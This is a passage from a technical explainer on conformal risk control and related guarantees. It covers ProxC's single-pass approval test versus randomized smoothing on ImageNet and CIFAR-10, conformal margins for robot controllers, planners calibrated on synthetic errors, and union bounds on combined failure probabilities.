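Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced such a version, conformal risk control, in 2022. The user defines a loss L(x, λ) between 0 and a known maximum B, where a higher λ makes the system more cautious. Raising λ must never raise the loss, and a high enough λ must bring the loss down to α or less. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(L(x₁, λ) + … + L(xₙ, λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

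If the new example is exchangeable with the n calibration examples, its expected loss is then at most α.

The extra B stands in for the unknown loss of the new example. If all n + 1 losses were known, a user could choose the smallest λ at which their average is at most α. The new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ would be at most α. The method picks a λ at least as high, because B is at least as large as the true loss. A higher λ can't raise the loss, so the expected loss at the method's λ is also at most α.

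Hulsman shows that conformal risk control gives the same sets as split conformal prediction when the loss is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. With the 19 calibration images and α = 0.1, the condition is (misses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1. This allows one miss, so the threshold is again 0.71. The loss can also be a fraction, such as the share of car pixels that a marked region leaves out. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 15%, these shares may total at most 14 across the images.

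### ProxC: one noisy pass instead of 1,950

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the many passes of randomized smoothing with a cheap test in a method they call ProxC. The test adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence in the predicted label is above λ. A false approval occurs when the test approves an altered input whose predicted label differs from that of the clean input. For every alteration within radius r, ProxC guarantees

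P(the prediction has changed and the test approves it) ≤ α.

Calibration works as follows.

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each calibration input. This requires no true labels.
2. Make one noisy copy of each calibration input and record the network's confidence in the predicted label.
3. For a given λ, count the inputs that have no certificate but would pass the test.
4. Choose the smallest λ for which (1 + count)/(n + 1) is at most α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

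If the clean input has a certificate, no permitted alteration can change its prediction, so a false approval is impossible. A false approval therefore requires that the clean input has no certificate, which the attacker can't influence, and that the altered input passes the test. The attacker can raise the chance of passing, but smoothing limits by how much. As in RCP1, the user allows for this by calibrating at a stricter level, α_r, which is 2.7% when α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5.

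The stricter level also determines how much calibration data the method needs. With α = 5%, the test approves nothing unless it has at least 62 calibration inputs at radius 0.25, or 244 at radius 0.5.

### Results on ImageNet

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested ProxC with a 50-layer network at radius 0.14 and α = 5%. In the fallback version, the user runs the full certificate on every input that fails the low-compute test.

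| Method | Inputs certified | Approved without a full certificate | Passes to certify | Passes including the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | – | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC, standalone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC with fallback | 72.35% | 2.29% | 779 | 829 |

Standalone ProxC predicts the label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies, so it needs 51 passes in total, including the one for approval. The saving is therefore a factor of 39, not 1,950. The variant ProxC-A uses a single noisy pass for both the label and the approval, but its guarantee applies to a label that can change from one draw of noise to the next.

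The fallback version certifies 2.29 percentage points more inputs than smoothing. This is exactly the share that the quick test approved without a full certificate, so the entire gain consists of approvals that may be wrong. The figure of 779 passes also seems slightly too low for this table. It matches a run in which 39.9% of inputs failed the quick test, but the table's 56.11% implies that 43.9% failed, which would require about 857 passes.

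Standalone ProxC both approved and correctly labelled 48.5% of the images, compared with 56.1% for smoothing. The Lipschitz network with 2 billion parameters reached 41.2% at almost the same radius, but its certificates hold for each input individually.

ProxC falls further behind smoothing at larger radii. With a vision transformer at radius 0.5, smoothing certified 68.4% of inputs and ProxC 37.5%. ProxC-H, a version with heavier calibration, certified 49.8%. Its calibration took 8 million passes, using 20,000 noisy copies of each of 400 images, but it only has to be run once.

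### What the marginal guarantee gives up

A smoothing certificate holds for the particular input, apart from a small chance of sampling error, whereas ProxC limits only an average over calibration sets, clean inputs and random noise. Any single ProxC approval may therefore be wrong, and the user can't tell which ones are.

The errors can also concentrate in some classes. On ImageNet at radius 0.12, the rate of approvals without a full certificate was 0% in the 100 best classes but 4.3% in the 100 worst, above the calibrated level of 3.0%. The rate also varies with the calibration set. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, its standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points with 50 calibration images and 0.8 with 500.

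Unlike a smoothing certificate, ProxC depends on exchangeability, so a hospital that buys a new scanner has to recalibrate. It can do this by running the full certificate on a few hundred recent scans, without labeling them.

The guarantee covers one draw of noise per input. An attacker who can resubmit the same altered image until it passes gets many draws, so the user would have to limit attempts.

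Under an attack designed for smoothed networks, ProxC's false approvals on CIFAR-10 averaged at most 0.7% at every radius from 0.06 upwards, well below the permitted 5%.

### Errors among approved inputs

The 5% limit applies to all inputs, but someone who acts only on approved predictions needs to know how many of those are wrong. That rate is

P(changed | approved) = P(changed and approved) / P(approved).

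A test that approved 5% of inputs and was wrong about every one of them would still meet the limit. In the ImageNet experiment, 2.29% of all inputs were approved without a full certificate, and these made up 4.1% of the approved inputs. The difference between the two percentages was larger for some CIFAR-10 classes at radius 0.12.

| Class | Approved without a full certificate | Approved in total | Share of approvals without a full certificate |
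|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 2.5% | 66.0% | 3.8% |
| Truck | 3.5% | 62.1% | 5.6% |
| Cat | 2.8% | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| Deer | 3.2% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| All ten classes | 2.8% | 47.0% | 6.0% |

Trucks had the highest rate over all inputs, but approved trucks were less than half as likely as approved deer to lack a certificate.

In an extreme case from an experiment with news articles, the test had to allow for five inserted words or word fragments. It approved 4.5% of the articles, and 3.3% of all articles were approved without a full certificate. That overall rate was within the 5% limit, but about 73% of the approvals lacked a full certificate. Many of these predictions may still have been stable, because the full certificate also covered deletions and substitutions.

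Conformal risk control can't directly limit the error rate among approved inputs, because a stricter test may raise it. Suppose a test approves 50 inputs, 2 of which are wrong, and a stricter version approves 10, 1 of which is wrong. The error rate rises from 4% to 10%. Hulsman describes a more general method, called learn then test, that treats choosing λ as testing several hypotheses and doesn't require the loss to fall as λ rises.

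### Controllers whose updates change the data

Bounds on score changes are also useful without an attacker. For example, a robot may steer with an imperfect model of its own motion. Its controller can keep a margin r by choosing only commands that are safe even if the robot's velocity differs from the model's prediction by up to r. If the model's error stays within r for a whole run, the robot never leaves the safe region during that run.

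The score of a run is the largest model error in it. If a user records n runs and then uses their conformal threshold q as the margin, the new margin changes the controller's commands, and therefore the runs, so the recorded runs are no longer exchangeable with future ones.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example in which a margin computed from one controller's runs makes the next controller unsafe. A point must stay at positions x ≥ 0. According to the model, a positive command moves the point to the right, but it actually moves the point to the left. The original controller gives only negative commands, so every recorded run is safe. With the margin computed from those runs, the new controller gives positive commands, and all of its runs leave the safe region.

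The solution is to limit how much an update can raise the score. If the margin changes from r to r′, the score of a run from the same starting point changes by at most κ|r′ − r|. The constant κ comes from the Lipschitz constants of the true motion, the model and the controller. The user then chooses the smallest new margin with

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If the old margin is 2.75, the threshold is 2.30 and κ is 0.3, the new margin is 2.40. This is the same kind of correction as in lip-rcp, but it uses the change in the margin instead of the perturbation radius. However, the user needs a bound on the true motion, which is unknown, and the theoretical value of κ grows exponentially with the length of a run.

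In one simulation, a robot crossed a maze with 17 round obstacles. Each of 20 rounds used 200 runs for calibration and 500 for evaluation, with κ = 0.3 and a target of 90%. The model error stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs with the corrected method, 87.2% when the margin was the latest threshold, and 66.8% when the margin came from the first round only. The experiment supports the bound on model error, but it doesn't show that the correction made the robot safer, because the robot avoided every collision with all three methods. The 99.8% rate also suggests that the corrected margin was larger than necessary.

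### Planners calibrated on generated data

A self-driving car predicts where other vehicles will go and leaves room for prediction errors. If traffic becomes denser, past errors may no longer be representative. *When Environments Shift* therefore trains a generative model to produce realistic prediction errors for the conditions the car currently observes. Split conformal prediction uses these synthetic errors as calibration data.

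The method measures the difference between the synthetic and real error distributions with the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A theorem about diffusion models bounds this distance using the model's error on a small validation set. The score divides each prediction error by its own constant and takes the largest result, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest of those constants. If the distance between the error distributions is at most 0.05 and σ_min is 0.5, the distance between the score distributions is at most 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

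The published correction adds 0.1 to the threshold, which would be valid if no score had to move by more than 0.1. But the 2-Wasserstein distance limits only an average, so a few scores may move much farther. At most a share (0.1/t)² of the scores moves farther than t, which is about 5% for t = 0.45. A valid correction by the Lévy–Prokhorov method could therefore calibrate for 95% coverage instead of 90% and add 0.45 to the threshold. The bound also relies on a Lipschitz constant of the generative model that was only estimated from random pairs of inputs, so the true constant may be higher.

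The simulation had one car and two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. The generative model was trained on five changed environments, and the planner was tested on those and five new ones. When the car planned its route only once, a fixed calibration set led to frequent collisions, and synthetic data without a correction led to some. Two corrected versions, one with the theoretical bound and one with a distance estimated from test data, had almost no collisions and met the 90% coverage target in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was low.

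Each planning step took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. This may be too slow for the simulated car, which moved in steps of an eighth of a second.

### Adding failure probabilities

A system that relies on several guarantees fails if any of them fails. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, even if the failures are dependent.

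Suppose a robot identifies one object per run using a label approved by ProxC, then moves with the corrected controller. ProxC allows a 5% rate of false approvals. Sampling error may make the smoothing certificates used in its calibration wrong, which adds 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 5.1%.

In the maze experiment, the controller's guarantee is that for at least 95% of calibration sets, the model error exceeds the margin in at most 10% of runs. If the user estimates κ from data with a 1% chance of error, the 95% drops to 94%. The overall success probability is then at least 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6%.

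The chance that the robot's label has changed or its model error exceeds the margin is therefore at most 5.1% + 15.4% = 20.5%. If each run required ten labels, the bound would be 51% + 15.4% = 66.4%. The 5% allowances for bad calibration sets also add up, reaching 100% over the 20 rounds of the maze experiment, so there is no guarantee that all 20 sets were good.

These sums are upper limits, and the actual failure rate may be much lower. To guarantee a lower total, the user has to make the individual parts stricter, which makes them less useful. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, lowering ProxC's α from 5% to 2% reduced the share of approved inputs from 47% to 30%.
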